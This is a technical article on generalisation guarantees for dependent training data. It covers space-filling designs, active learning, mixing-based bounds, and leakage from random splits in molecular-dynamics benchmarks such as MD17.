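1. Given the pool, the M training tuples are independent draws from all the tuples that the pool can form. Their average loss is close to the average over all those tuples, with an error that shrinks like 1/√M.
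2. The average over all possible tuples is close to the true risk, with an error that shrinks like 1/√Ñ. Here Ñ is roughly the number of disjoint tuples that the pool can supply for its scarcest class.

A pool of 1,000 images in ten equal classes can form about 5 × 10¹⁷ tuples with five negatives each, but Ñ is only 50. Sampling a million tuples makes the first error negligible and leaves the second unchanged. The figure of 50 is probably too pessimistic because it comes from handling each class separately. Nong and Ledent conjecture that a better argument exists.

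Reusing the pool is still worthwhile when the alternative is the few independent tuples that the same data allows. In an experiment on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, small networks were trained first on 100 disjoint tuples and then on tuples recombined from the same images. The recombined tuples soon gave better results, and as their number grew, the results approached those from training on every possible tuple.

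### Points spread out on purpose

Independent draws form clusters and leave gaps. A space-filling design avoids this by making the inputs depend on each other. The best-known example is Latin hypercube sampling, which McKay and colleagues introduced in 1979.

1. Divide the range of each input into n intervals of equal probability.
2. For each input separately, shuffle the intervals and assign one to each run.
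3. Draw each run's value at random from within its interval.

With 100 simulated throws, exactly one tailwind comes from each hundredth of the tailwind distribution, and likewise for the angle. Each throw on its own has the same distribution as an independent throw, so the average output is still unbiased. But the throws are dependent, because if one has a tailwind from the strongest hundredth, no other can.

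This dependence improves averages. An independent sample may by chance contain too many strong winds, which pushes the average distance up, and the design removes that kind of luck for each input. Lin and Tang (2022), in *Latin Hypercubes and Space-filling Designs*, present a formula for the gain that Stein proved in 1987. For an output f with independent inputs x₁ to x_d,

Var(average) ≈ (1/n) · (Var[f] − Σⱼ Var[fⱼ(xⱼ)]),

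where fⱼ is the main effect of input j, meaning the change in the expected output as that input varies and the others stay random. Suppose there are two inputs, each uniform between 0 and 1. For their product, the main effects make up six sevenths of the variance, and the design removes that share. For their sum, nothing is left in the brackets, and only a tiny error remains. With 100 runs, the standard error of the average sum is 0.0004, compared with 0.041 for independent draws. If the output depends only on how the inputs combine, there is no gain. The design balances only one input at a time, and Lin and Tang show a random Latin hypercube whose points lie roughly along a diagonal, with large empty areas on either side.

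*Robust estimation with latin hypercube sampling* (Hakimi, 2025) extends the result from averages to many fitted parameters, including maximum-likelihood estimates. For large n, their variance is also smaller than with i.i.d. samples.

Sobol' sequences are lists of points, calculated without randomness, that balance several inputs at once. *On dropping the first Sobol' point* (Owen, 2020) shows the first 16 points in two dimensions. If we cut the unit square into 16 equal squares, each contains exactly one point, and so does each of 16 vertical strips, 16 horizontal strips and 32 other rectangles. For 16 independent points, the chance of filling the 16 squares alone is about 1 in 900,000. Random scrambling makes each point uniformly distributed while preserving the balance. Using 100 times as many runs reduces the error tenfold with independent draws, but can reduce it almost a thousandfold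 with scrambled Sobol' points and a smooth function.

Habits from MCMC are harmful with Sobol' points. Some people skip the first point, much like a burn-in. In the 16-point example, that leaves one square empty and puts two points in another. Owen found that when the first scrambled point was skipped, the error fell only about tenfold for every tenfold increase in runs, instead of about thirtyfold. Thinning also destroys the balance, as does using 1,000 points instead of 1,024.

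The usual error formulas do not apply to these designs. In the example of the sum, the ordinary standard error (the spread of the outputs divided by √n) would be about 0.041, a hundred times too large. The proof of Hoeffding's inequality also fails, because one step requires independence. For Latin hypercubes, *On Negative Dependence Properties of Latin Hypercube Samples and Scrambled Nets* (2021) gives bounds of the same type for the share of points in box-shaped regions, with an extra factor of up to e^d for d inputs. For three inputs that factor is about 20, which raises the number of runs needed for a margin of 0.05 from 738 to 1,338. These bounds cover only boxes, and the region where a model makes mistakes may have another shape.

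Unscrambled Sobol' points are deterministic. The Koksma-Hlawka inequality guarantees that their error is at most a measure of how unevenly the points fill the space times a measure of how much the function varies. But Owen (2025), in *Error estimation for quasi-Monte Carlo*, points out that calculating the function's variation is far harder than calculating the average itself. The practical remedy is to scramble the sequence several times independently. Ten scrambles of 1,024 points give ten i.i.d. averages, and an ordinary confidence interval computed from them works surprisingly well in tests. The independent sample size is 10, although the simulator ran 10,240 times.

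*Enhancing accuracy of deep learning algorithms by training with low-discrepancy sequences* (Mishra and Rusch, 2020) uses Sobol' points to train neural networks that imitate computationally intensive simulators. It applies the Koksma-Hlawka inequality to the network's error and obtains a generalisation gap of order (log N)^d / N for N training points and d inputs, without assuming independence. The bound is less informative than it seems, because (log N)^d / N is above 100 with six inputs and 1,000 points. Its constant factor also depends on how much the trained network varies, which may grow as the network fits more points.

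Their experiments gave more encouraging but mixed results. On a smooth function of three inputs, Sobol' points gave much lower errors than random points for networks built from smooth units, but no clear advantage for networks built from ReLU units, a common type with a sharp corner, for which the theoretical bound can be infinite. Sobol' points also gave much lower errors on a function of six inputs, but there Mishra and Rusch compared the best network trained on Sobol' points with the average of 100 networks trained on random points.

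Someone who trains on Sobol' points can still get an ordinary guarantee for the finished model by testing it on independent runs.

### Letting the learner choose the next run

In active learning, the learner uses the results so far to choose the next case. Suppose simulated students pass exactly when their grade is above an unknown cut-off between 0 and 100. A learner that always tests the middle of the remaining range locates the cut-off to within one point in seven runs. With grades drawn independently and uniformly, it takes about 300 runs for a 95% chance that at least one grade lands within a point above the cut-off. But the seven chosen grades cluster around the cut-off, and each one after the first depends on earlier results, so they are neither independent nor identically distributed. A model's error rate on them is a poor estimate of its risk.

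If the choice of cases keeps some randomness, weighting each chosen case can remove the bias, as in *Importance Weighted Active Learning* (Beygelzimer, 2008). In the simplest version, cases arrive from the stated distribution, and the learner examines each one with a probability p that may depend on everything seen before. An examined case gets a weight of 1/p, and a skipped case counts as zero. The expected contribution of a case is then p × (loss/p), which equals its loss for any p above zero. *On the reusability of samples in active learning* (2022) notes that the weights add variance.

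Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, show that simple weighting fails when the learner picks from a fixed pool of N cases without replacement, because cases already picked cannot come up again. Their basic estimator weights the new loss by 1/(Nq), where q was the probability of picking that case, and adds 1/N times the sum of the losses already seen. The weighted term estimates the contribution of the remaining cases and the rest is known exactly, so the total has the right expected value, provided every remaining case had a non-zero chance of selection. An improved version gave better fits in linear regression. For neural networks, removing the bias often made no difference or made the results worse. They conclude that the biased choice of cases can offset some of the overfitting in such models.

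In reinforcement learning, the learner's behaviour also affects what the simulator does next. Successive states are dependent, and their distribution changes as the program learns. In the pole-balancing task CartPole, for example, an untrained program drops the pole almost at once, so nearly all its data show a falling pole, while a skilled program's data show a mostly upright one. Many programs store past states and train on random draws from them. This changes the order in which the learner sees the states, but the old ones still come from earlier behaviour.

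A weaker guarantee holds even here. Let Zₜ be the loss of a fixed model at step t, between 0 and 1, and let μₜ be its expected value given everything that happened before. The differences Zₜ − μₜ have mean zero given the past, so their running sum is a martingale. The proof of Hoeffding's inequality uses independence only to split the mean of a product into a product of means. For a martingale, we can instead remove the factors one at a time, starting with the last. Given the history, all the other factors are fixed, and Hoeffding's lemma bounds the mean of the last one by exp(λ²/8). Repeating this for all n steps again gives a bound of 2·exp(−2nε²), here on the probability that the average difference is at least ε away from zero. This is a form of the Azuma-Hoeffding inequality.

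After 738 steps, the average loss is within 0.05 of the average of the μₜ with 95% probability, however the learner chose its data. *A Unified Approach to Learning Ising Models* (2023) describes these expected values as path-dependent, since they depend on where the process went. They may be far from the risk. For one coin toss copied n times, μ₁ is 1/2 and every later μₜ equals the first result. The two averages differ by exactly 1/(2n), so the guarantee holds, but it gives no information about fresh tosses.

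The inequality is useful when μₜ has a known relation to the risk. Beygelzimer's weights provide one, because every weighted loss has the risk as its expected value. Large weights increase the number of cases required, as they do for weighted simulation pairs. Online training on fresh simulations also provides a known relation, because μₜ is then the risk of the model at step t.

Choosing a model from an infinite class is harder with adaptive data than with i.i.d. data. Suppose each simulated student passes or fails by the toss of a fair coin. The next student's grade is lower after a pass and higher after a fail, always at the midpoint of the remaining range. Some real-valued threshold fits all the results so far, although every threshold has an expected loss of 1/2 at each step. The gap between that threshold's training loss and its expected loss is therefore 1/2 however many students are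 simulated, while about 51,000 i.i.d. students were enough to guarantee a gap below 0.05 for all thresholds. *Learning From An Optimization Viewpoint* (2012) replaces the classical measures of a class's size with sequential ones, which account for data that depend on earlier results. A finite class does not have this problem because the union bound still holds.

For a final test, the simplest solution is to stop the program from learning. Once its behaviour no longer changes, episodes that start afresh are i.i.d., just as separate years of simulated weather are.

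## How much does dependence weaken a generalisation guarantee?

Dependence always weakens the guarantee when the goal is to estimate one model's risk from a slowly changing sequence, and it can take several hundred times as many samples to match the guarantee for independent data. In some other learning problems, dependence has almost no effect. The standard proof for dependent data usually overstates the loss.

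The sequence from the previous section, in which each value is 0.99 times the last plus fresh noise, shows the size of the effect. Suppose the noise is Gaussian, the first value is drawn from the long-run distribution, and a fixed model has a loss between 0 and 1 on each of 100,000 states. We want a 95% confidence bound on the gap between the average loss and the risk under the long-run distribution.

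The classical proofs do not apply to dependent data. Hoeffding's inequality needs independence, and the proofs for infinite hypothesis classes swap points between the sample and a second, hypothetical one. *Information-Theoretic Analysis of Next-Token Prediction under Markovian Data* (2026) explains that the swap fails for a Markov chain, a sequence in which the next state depends only on the current one, because exchanging one point for an independent one disturbs the points around it.

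### Beta-mixing

A rigorous guarantee needs a condition on how fast the sequence mixes. Among several ways to measure mixing, learning theorists most often use the beta-mixing coefficient. Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2008), in *Rademacher Complexity Bounds for Non-I.I.D. Processes*, define it for a stationary sequence, meaning one whose joint distribution does not change when we shift the time index:

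β(k) = supₙ E[ sup_A | Pr(A | everything up to time n) − Pr(A) | ].

Here A ranges over all events that concern only times n + k and later. Knowing the whole past up to time n can change the probability of such an event, and β(k) is the largest such change, averaged over possible pasts. Independent samples have β(k) = 0. A sequence is beta-mixing if β(k) goes to zero as k grows.

A toy weather simulator has two states, sun and rain, and each day it keeps the previous day's weather with probability 0.95. In the long run each state has probability 1/2. If it is sunny today, the probability of sun in k days is 1/2 + 1/2 × 0.9^k, so β(k) = 1/2 × 0.9^k. That is 0.17 after ten days and 0.003 after fifty. The 0.9 is λ₂, the second eigenvalue of the table of transition probabilities. *Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift* (2026) uses the general bound, β(k)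 ≤ C|λ₂|^k, to compute effective sample sizes from such a table.

For the 0.99 sequence, β(k) is about 0.32 × 0.99^k for large k, which is about 1.4 in 100,000 at a gap of 1,000 steps.

The simulator's author can sometimes work out β(k) from the program, but may not be able to estimate it from a single run. For example, if a chain almost never crosses between two equally likely peaks, like the flat and steep throws, β(k) stays near 1/2 for any practical gap k, but a run that stays at one peak may not show this.

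### The blocking proof

Bin Yu's 1994 proof reduces the dependent case to the independent one, building on an idea that Sergei Bernstein published in 1927. Mohri and Rostamizadeh use the same construction.

1. Cut the sequence into 100 consecutive blocks of 1,000 states, and separate the 50 odd-numbered blocks from the 50 even-numbered ones.
2. The overall average loss is the mean of the odd-block average and the even-block average. If the overall average misses the risk by ε or more, at least one of the two halves does too. Both halves have the same distribution, so the probability of a miss is at most twice the probability for the odd blocks.
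3. A gap of 1,000 states separates each odd block from the next. Replace the 50 odd blocks with 50 independent blocks, each with the same internal distribution as before. Yu showed that for μ blocks with gaps of length a, this changes the probability of any event by at most (μ − 1)β(a).
4. The average loss within each independent block is a number between 0 and 1. Hoeffding's inequality for 50 such numbers bounds the probability of a miss by 2·exp(−2 × 50 × ε²).
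5. Putting the pieces together, the probability that the overall average misses the risk by ε or more is at most 4·exp(−2με²) + 2(μ − 1)β(a).

*Effective Sample Size and Generalization Bounds for Temporal Networks* (2025) describes the replacement step more concretely, for the case where one point is taken from each block. One can generate the dependent points and a set of independent points together so that the two sets differ with probability at most the number of gaps times the mixing coefficient. Any guarantee for the independent points then holds for the dependent ones, with that probability added to its chance of failure.

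In the example, the mixing term is 2 × 49 × 0.000014, or about 0.001, which is a small part of the 5% allowance. Solving for ε gives 0.21.

Choosing a better block length hardly helps. Shortening the blocks gives more of them but leaves smaller gaps between them. With blocks of 800 the margin is 0.19. With blocks of 500 the mixing term alone is 0.41, above the permitted 0.05, so there is no guarantee.

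Mohri and Rostamizadeh cover a whole hypothesis class by adding a term that measures how well the class can fit random signs on μ independent points. For a finite class, a union bound is enough. Using the run to choose among 101 models, such as the teacher's whole-number thresholds, raises the margin from 0.21 to 0.30.

### Why the answers differ by a factor of fifty

If we wrongly treated all 100,000 states as independent, Hoeffding's inequality would give a margin of 0.004. Blocking gives 0.21. The true margin lies between the two, and other methods can estimate it roughly.

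One estimate of the margin uses the effective sample size of 502. A loss between 0 and 1 has a standard deviation of at most 0.5, so the 95% margin is about 1.96 × 0.5/√502, or 0.04. In this Gaussian sequence no function of the state has stronger correlations over time than the state itself, so the effective sample size is at least 502 for any loss. The margin is not a guarantee, because the calculation assumes that the average loss is approximately normal, though that assumption is reasonable here.

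Fan, Jiang and Sun (2018), in *Hoeffding's Lemma for General Markov Chains and Its Applications to Statistical Learning*, supply the guarantee. Let λ be the largest correlation that a function of one state can have with a function of the next. For a bounded loss on a stationary Markov chain, Hoeffding's inequality holds if we divide n by

(1 + λ)/(1 − λ).

With λ = 0.99, this factor is 199, which equals the integrated autocorrelation time of the sequence, and the margin is 0.06. Estimating a risk to within 0.05 at 95% confidence therefore takes about 147,000 states, compared with 738 independent cases.

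So a rigorous margin of 0.06 exists, and most of the 0.21 comes from the blocking proof, which loses information in two places. First, it requires both halves of the data to be accurate separately, which wastes about half the sample. Second, it uses Hoeffding's inequality, which relies only on the fact that a block average lies between 0 and 1. The inequality therefore allows for block averages that are 0 half the time and 1 half the time, which could happen only if all 1,000 states in a block had the same loss. The average over a real block varies much less, about as much as an average of five or six independent states.

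The same proof still gives a margin of 0.21 for 100,000 independent samples cut into the same blocks, which confirms that the margin is an artefact of the proof.

Discarding data can even improve the bound. If we keep only every 1,000th state of the dependent sequence and treat the remaining 100 as nearly independent, we get a margin of 0.14, compared with 0.21 from all 100,000, even though those 100 states cannot contain more information than the full run.

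Metakalard, Lauer and colleagues (2026), in *Uniform Error Bounds for Quantized Dynamical Models*, compare the two approaches on a sequence with a coefficient of 0.5 instead of 0.99. Their model has a single parameter stored in 32 bits, so the union bound covers about 4 billion models, and clipping limits the squared loss to 36. With 200,000 observations and blocks of 17, the shortest their proof permits, the block bound allows the risk to exceed an empirical risk of about 1 by up to 3.3, while their bound for spaced points allows up to 0.63. Part of the improvement comes from using the variance of the loss as well as its range.

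### Bernstein's inequality keeps the block length out of the main term

Bernstein's inequality is a relative of Hoeffding's that takes the variance into account. For μ independent numbers between 0 and 1 with variance v, the probability that their average misses its expected value by ε or more is at most

2·exp(−με² / (2v + 2ε/3)).

Apply this in the fourth step of the blocking proof, with v as the variance of a block average. If L is the logarithm that comes from the confidence level, the margin is at most

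√(2vL/μ) + 2L/(3μ).

For blocks much longer than the correlations, v is about σ²τ/a, where σ² is the variance of the loss on one state, τ the autocorrelation time and a the block length. With N states there are μ = N/(2a) odd blocks, so a cancels in v/μ and the first term becomes √(4σ²τL/N). This term depends on the actual strength of the dependence, τ, but not on the block length we chose. The second term, 4aL/(3N), still depends on the block length, but it shrinks like 1/N while the first shrinks like 1/√N.

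The table gives the 95% margins for the 0.99 sequence, assuming the largest possible loss variance, 1/4. The blocks and spacings are 1,000 states long in the shorter run and 1,500 in the longer one.

| Method | 100,000 states | 10 million states |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding, wrongly assuming independence | 0.004 | 0.0004 |
| Normal approximation with effective sample size | 0.04 | 0.004 |
| Hoeffding for Markov chains (Fan and colleagues) | 0.06 | 0.006 |
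| Blocks with Bernstein | 0.12 | 0.009 |
| Widely spaced states with Hoeffding | 0.14 | 0.017 |
| Blocks with Hoeffding | 0.21 | 0.026 |

In the shorter run, Bernstein's second term is still large, so the gain is modest. In the longer run, the Bernstein margin is about one and a half times as large as the margin from the Markov chain inequality, and the Hoeffding margin is more than four times as large. These calculations use the known correlations of the sequence. With real data, one would first have to estimate or bound the variance of a block.

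Blocks remain useful even though the inequality from Fan and colleagues gives better numbers, because that inequality requires a Markov chain and a bounded loss. They prove that it can fail for unbounded functions even when each individual value is normally distributed.

### When learning costs almost nothing extra

These margins apply to one fixed model. A learner searches a whole class, and a plain union bound over the class brings the block length back into the main term. Ziemann, Tu and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Rates in Dependent Learning Theory*, found a way around this for the squared loss. Let f̂ be the model with the lowest training loss and f* the best model in the class. For a class with d parameters, their result has the form

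average of (f̂ − f*)² ≤ c · V · (d + ln(1/δ)) / n,

with probability at least 1 − 4δ, where c is a fixed constant and V is a variance that describes how the prediction errors interact with the class. Neither the block length nor the mixing time appears as a separate factor. The result needs several conditions.

- The data are stationary and mix fast enough. If β(k) falls exponentially, blocks somewhat longer than the mixing time suffice.
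- The class is convex, or it contains the true average of the output for every input.
- Functions in the class that are small on average cannot be extremely large in rare places. Finite classes, bounded smooth functions and many parametric models satisfy this.
- The sample is larger than a minimum size, the burn-in, which does grow with the mixing time.

Dependence can still enter through V. Suppose a simulator's input x follows the 0.99 sequence, scaled to variance 1, and its output is a slope times x plus noise of variance 1. If the noise is fresh at every step, the least-squares estimate of the slope from 100,000 states has a standard error of about 0.003, as it would with independent inputs. If the noise follows its own 0.99 sequence, the standard error is about 0.03. Fresh noise is equally likely to push the estimate up or down at each step, whatever came before, so the errors do not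 accumulate in one direction.

The result limits how much worse the fitted model is than the best in its class, but not the difference between a model's empirical risk and its risk, which was the question that opened this section. A developer might therefore learn a good model from a slowly mixing run and still be unable to certify its risk from that run. The relevant figure for certifying the risk would be the margin of 0.06. The result also covers only the squared loss, so it does not apply to the teacher who counts wrong predictions of pass and fail.

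### When slow mixing really does cost samples

Some sequences contain too little information for any method to do well. For example, if each state is an exact copy of the last with probability 0.99 and a fresh draw otherwise, a run of 100,000 states contains only about 1,000 fresh draws. If the outputs are copied along with the states, no learning algorithm can get more independent samples from the run than those draws.

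The ordinary average does worse still, with an effective sample size of about 502, because it gives more weight to draws that happen to be copied many times. Fan and colleagues use this sequence to prove that no factor smaller than their (1 + λ)/(1 − λ) is possible.

*Least Squares Regression with Markovian Data* (Bresler, Nagaraj and colleagues, 2020) gives lower bounds for linear regression that hold for every algorithm. The mixing time τ_mix is the number of steps after which the distribution of the state is within 1/4 of the long-run distribution, whatever the starting point. The effect of dependence varies with the noise, which is the difference between the actual output and the best linear prediction.

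If the noise can depend on the input, the excess loss due to noise is at least of order τ_mix·σ²d/T, where τ_mix is the mixing time, σ² the noise variance, d the number of inputs and T the number of samples. With independent samples it would be σ²d/T. Noise depends on the input when, for instance, someone fits a straight line to a curved relationship. The error at a given input is then always the same, so seeing that input again adds no information. For noise of this kind, a crude algorithm that uses one sample per mixing time and ignores the others is optimal up to logarithmic factors.

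If the noise is independent of the input and drawn afresh at every step, the factor τ_mix disappears from this term. Repeated visits then help by averaging out the noise. This result agrees with the slope example and with Ziemann and colleagues.

Dependence can also slow learning when the data contain no noise. A learner has to correct its initial guess, and Bresler and colleagues prove that in the worst case every algorithm does this more slowly by a factor of τ_mix, because the sequence takes longer to reach all the inputs that matter.

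The usual training method can do worse than these limits. When the noise is independent, stochastic gradient descent with a fixed step size, going through the data in order, needs about τ_mix times as much data as the best algorithm. When the noise depends on the input, the method may settle on the wrong answer however long it runs. Experience replay, which trains on random draws from stored states, improved the rate by a factor of about √τ_mix in a Gaussian sequence like the one here, or about ten for a mixing time of 100.

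Classification has a similar limit. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026) state in *Minimax Optimality and Spectral Routing for Majority-Vote Ensembles under Markov Dependence* that, over a broad family of Markov chains, no method can guarantee an excess error rate below a constant times √(τ_mix/n). The sequence of copies makes this plausible, because its n examples contain only about n/τ_mix independent ones, and the excess error of a classifier trained on m independent examples falls only as 1/√m in the worst case.

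Their own proof uses a smoother Gaussian sequence. The proof outline bounds the information that the inputs give about the correct classifier but omits the information from the labels, so the argument from copies is safer support for the conclusion. They also argue that bagging, which trains many classifiers on random subsets and takes a vote, loses a further factor of √τ_mix, about seven for a mixing time of 50.

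### Rates that match the independent case

According to several recent results, learning from dependent data is about as good as learning from independent data. This is correct for the rates, but the rates omit a constant that can be large.

Amorino, Brownlees and Ghosh (2026), in *Concentration Inequalities for Suprema of Empirical Processes with Dependent Data*, study models that minimise the average squared loss on a beta-mixing sequence, including neural networks with one hidden layer. The risk approaches the best achievable in the class at the classical rate, with an effective sample size in place of the number of observations. The user of the theorem chooses this size, and a larger value tightens the main terms but increases the mixing term. For the 0.99 sequence, keeping the mixing term as small as in the blocking example would mean choosing about 100, although the sequence carries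 as much information as about 500 independent states for estimating an average.

Kohler, Krzyżak and Römer (2026), in *Estimation of a regression function from dependent data*, analyse deep networks trained by gradient descent on dependent data. For a function of d inputs with smoothness p, the expected squared error after n samples is at most a constant times n^(−2p/(2p+d)+ε), for any ε above zero. The same rate holds for independent data. With p = 2 and four inputs, the bound falls roughly like 1/√n. If the data have twelve inputs but lie on a four-dimensional surface, the rate is the same as for four inputs.

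The small ε absorbs the difference between the two cases. When β(k) falls exponentially, block length needs to grow only like ln n, so the effective sample size is n divided by a multiple of ln n, and any such multiple is eventually smaller than n^ε. But the rate omits constant factors such as 199, which someone with 100,000 correlated states needs to know.

### Several noisy copies of each example

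Several noisy versions of one image are dependent samples, like several camera views of one scene. Diffusion models train on these noisy versions. A program mixes a clean image with random noise, and the model learns to predict the noise.

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Kernel Regression in Structured Non-IID Settings*, analyse this design for kernel ridge regression, a method that predicts from similarity to the training examples and penalises complicated functions. With n clean examples and k noisy copies of each, the part of their error bound that comes from noise is proportional to

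r/n + (1 − r)/(nk),

where r, between 0 and 1, measures how similar two copies of the same example are. The expression equals (1 + (k − 1)r)/(nk), which is the design effect for images of the same scene divided by the total number of samples.

A dataset with ten noisy copies of each of 1,000 examples has 10,000 samples. If the correlation r between copies of the same example is 0.9, those samples are worth about 1,100 independent ones, so the copies add little. If r is 0.1, they are worth about 5,300. Copies therefore help most when the noise is strong relative to the signal.

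Older bounds for mixing sequences suggest the opposite. According to Zhang and colleagues, they give an error of order √(k/n) for this design, so ten copies of each example would roughly triple the error compared with one. This increase is another artefact of the bounds, since extra copies cannot remove information from the original data. Their proof avoids it by repeatedly cutting gaps out of the sequence and applying a Bernstein-type inequality to the independent pieces that remain.

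They also ran an experiment with a fixed total number of samples. Small networks learned to remove noise from numbers drawn from two narrow clusters, with 128 samples in each training batch. One copy per example worked best at the two lower noise levels, while several copies of fewer examples worked better at the two highest.

The formula does not predict that last result, because for a fixed total nk its value is smallest at k = 1 for any positive r. It does predict that copies do little harm when noise dominates. If two copies have a correlation of 0.1, using nine copies of each example makes the noise term less than twice as large as using 128 separate examples would. The experiment suggests that dependence sometimes helps training slightly, for reasons the theory has not yet identified.

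### Guarantees that do not need mixing

Beta-mixing is a strong requirement, and some harmless sequences fail it. Suppose a simulator's state is a number between 0 and 1. At each step the program tosses a fair coin, adds 1 for heads or 0 for tails, and divides by 2. The effect of the starting value halves at each step, and after twenty steps it is less than one millionth. Yet β(k) equals 1 for every k, because the starting value limits the state k steps later to a finite list of values, and the long-run distribution, which is uniform, gives that list probability zero.

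*Rademacher Learning Rates for Iterated Random Functions* (Sandrić, 2025) gives a guarantee for such cases. It assumes that one step of the simulator, applied with the same random numbers to two different states, brings them closer on average by a factor ℓ below 1. The loss must be bounded and must change only slightly when the state changes slightly, which excludes a loss that jumps from 0 to 1. The resulting bound resembles the one for independent samples, with n multiplied by (1 − ℓ)². For the coin simulator ℓ is 1/2, so the guarantee requires four times as many samples. For a sequence with ℓ = 0.99 it requires 10,000 times as many, so 100,000 states would count as ten. For slow sequences, this bound is even more pessimistic than the one from blocking.

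Learning the parameters of a linear dynamical system is the most striking case in which mixing is unnecessary. Suppose each state is a times the previous one plus fresh noise, and we want to estimate a from one run. The least-squares estimate has the error

(Σ xₜ · noiseₜ) / (Σ xₜ²).

The next noise value has mean zero whatever happened earlier, so the numerator is a martingale. Its typical size is the noise's standard deviation times √(Σ xₜ²). Dividing by Σ xₜ² gives an error of about the noise's standard deviation over √(Σ xₜ²). The error is smaller when the states are larger, as they are in slowly mixing systems. With 100,000 steps, the standard error is about 0.003 for a = 0.5 and 0.0004 for a = 0.99.

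At a = 1 the sequence is a random walk, which never settles into a long-run distribution and never mixes. The blocking proof needs mixing, so it doesn't apply here, but the error is now only about one or two in 100,000. Ziemann and colleagues credit results of this kind to Simchowitz and other researchers, who showed from 2018 onwards that one can identify such systems without mixing, at the independent-data rate or better.

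This guarantee is about the coefficient a. A random walk has no stationary distribution from which to draw a new case, so it has no risk as defined for the teacher's threshold. The guarantee also depends on the noise being fresh at each step. If the true coefficient is 0.5 but each noise term is 0.9 times the previous one plus a fresh draw, the least-squares estimate converges to about 0.97, and a longer run does not correct it.

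Metakalard and colleagues add that these sharp results work for particular combinations of a model and an estimator, usually linear ones where the estimate has an explicit formula. They study systems that switch between several linear rules at unknown times. Fitting such a system is a hard search problem that people solve with heuristics, so there is no formula for the estimate and no martingale to analyse. They therefore return to bounds that hold for every model in the class, which require mixing.

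## What happens to test scores when dependent samples are split at random?

The scores are usually too good, because a random split puts near-copies of the test cases into the training set. This is a form of leakage, meaning that information about the test cases reaches the model during training. In the previous section, dependence made the average loss of a fixed model less precise but did not bias it. Here, leakage biases the score, nearly always in the model's favour.

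The sequence of copies from the previous section, in which only about one state in a hundred is a fresh draw, shows how misleading a random split can be. Suppose each fresh draw comes with the result of a fair coin toss, and the simulator copies the result along with the state. The toss is unpredictable, so every model has a risk of 1/2 on a new run. But if we shuffle 100,000 states, train on 80% of them and test on the rest, a model that only looks up the identical state in the training set and repeats its result will make one or two mistakes on the 20,000 test states. It has to guess only when the training set contains no copy of the test state.

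Because of the shuffle, that score is a fair estimate for other states from the same pool. If a disk error wiped out a few results from this run, the lookup would restore them almost perfectly. But the score doesn't show how well the model would do on a second run. Saving the same run more often would improve the score further without making the model any better on new runs.

Real simulations seldom repeat a state exactly, but neighbouring frames (the saved states of a run) are often so alike that a model only has to interpolate between them. Flexible models gain the most from this. Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, copied test rows into the training sets of about 2,000 real tables. The copies raised the scores of all six algorithms, but they helped nearest-neighbour methods and unrestricted decision trees, which can memorise individual rows, much more than simple algorithms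 such as logistic regression. Roth also cites a survey by Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan that by mid-2024 had found some kind of leakage in 648 papers across 30 fields.

### The MD17 benchmark

A well-known case comes from chemistry. Molecular dynamics programs simulate moving atoms by repeatedly calculating the force on each one and then moving them all slightly. Calculating these forces from quantum mechanics takes a lot of computing, so researchers train models to predict a molecule's energy and forces from the positions of its atoms. MD17, which Chmiela and colleagues published in 2017, became a standard benchmark for these models. It contains simulated trajectories of ten small molecules, from about 100,000 frames for azobenzene to 993,237 for malonaldehyde. Researchers trained several well-known models on 50,000 of these frames.

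Christensen and von Lilienfeld (2020), in *On the role of gradients for machine learning of molecular energies*, revised the benchmark because the original energies and forces contained numerical noise. They drew 100,000 structures at random from each molecule's trajectory and recalculated their energies and forces with much stricter numerical settings.

*Revised MD17 dataset* (2020) warns that the structures come from a time series and that the autocorrelation of the original data shows their dependence. It tells users to train on at most 1,000 structures from the revised dataset and at most 50 from the original. Because of both the dependence and the noise, it says that results already published with 50,000 original structures "should be considered meaningless". The researchers who released the dataset used at most 1,000 training structures in their own experiments.

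The aspirin trajectory has 211,762 frames. When 50,000 training frames are chosen at random, a test frame is on average about two frames from the nearest training frame. Limiting the training set to 1,000 frames increases that average distance to about 106 frames.

The limit of 1,000 is a rule of thumb, applied to every molecule even though the longest original trajectory has ten times as many frames as the shortest. It also reduces only one kind of dependence, because the training and test frames still come from the same simulation of the same molecule. *Beyond MD17* (2023) describes both versions of the benchmark as strongly biased towards shapes close to the molecule's equilibrium. A model can therefore score well without learning what happens when a bond stretches far or breaks.

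### Whether researchers follow the advice

Practice is mixed. The documentation for *torch_geometric.datasets.MD17* in PyTorch Geometric, a widely used machine-learning library, repeats the warning but gives a limit of 1,000 training structures for both versions, which is 20 times what Christensen and von Lilienfeld allow for the original data. *Variational Quantum Circuit Parameterization of SchNet* (2026) trains on 1,000 original structures per molecule, which is within the library's limit but exceeds theirs. *Orchestr.AI* (2026) follows the advice fully, using the revised data with 950 structures for training, 50 for validation and the five splits that came with the dataset.

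Other researchers exceed both limits. *Beyond Force Metrics* (2025) trains a model on 9,500 original aspirin structures. *Machine Learning Hamiltonians are Accurate Energy-Force Predictors* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a paper at one of the main machine-learning conferences, uses 25,000 shuffled training structures per molecule. It reports energy errors up to 20 times lower than those of NequIP, a leading model of the usual kind. The competing models were also retrained on the paper's benchmark, so the comparison is a reasonable test of which model best fills in frames of a known trajectory, but much weaker evidence about a new one. The paper also tests on QH9, a collection of many different molecules, and includes splits that are meant to be out of distribution.

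Capping the number of training frames can also be inadequate when the run is short, because what matters is how far apart in time the training and test frames are. In *Benchmarking Compositional Generalisation for Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials*, Nourollah, Leoni and colleagues (2026) sampled 1,000 training snapshots per molecule from trajectories of at least 2,000. This is within the cap, but it can be half of a run. If the sampling is random, three quarters of the test snapshots from such a run have a training snapshot right next to them.

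Their main test avoids the problem by using molecules absent from training. Most models handled longer chains of a familiar type, but on the other four tasks the errors were often ten times as large as on unseen snapshots of the training molecules. The models that did best on familiar molecules were not always the best on new ones. Switching to new molecules also changes the distribution, so leakage explains at most part of the tenfold gap.

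### Furan in water

Tiefenbacher, Bachmair and colleagues (2025) directly compared the two ways of splitting in *Excited-state nonadiabatic dynamics in explicit solvent using machine learned interatomic potentials*. They simulated furan, a small ring-shaped molecule, in water after it absorbs light. Furan loses the extra energy within a few hundred femtoseconds (1 fs is 10⁻¹⁵ seconds) by dropping through a series of electronic states. Their 46 simulations of up to 330 fs, with a frame every 0.5 fs, produced 28,935 frames. They then trained neural networks to predict the energies and forces in five electronic states.

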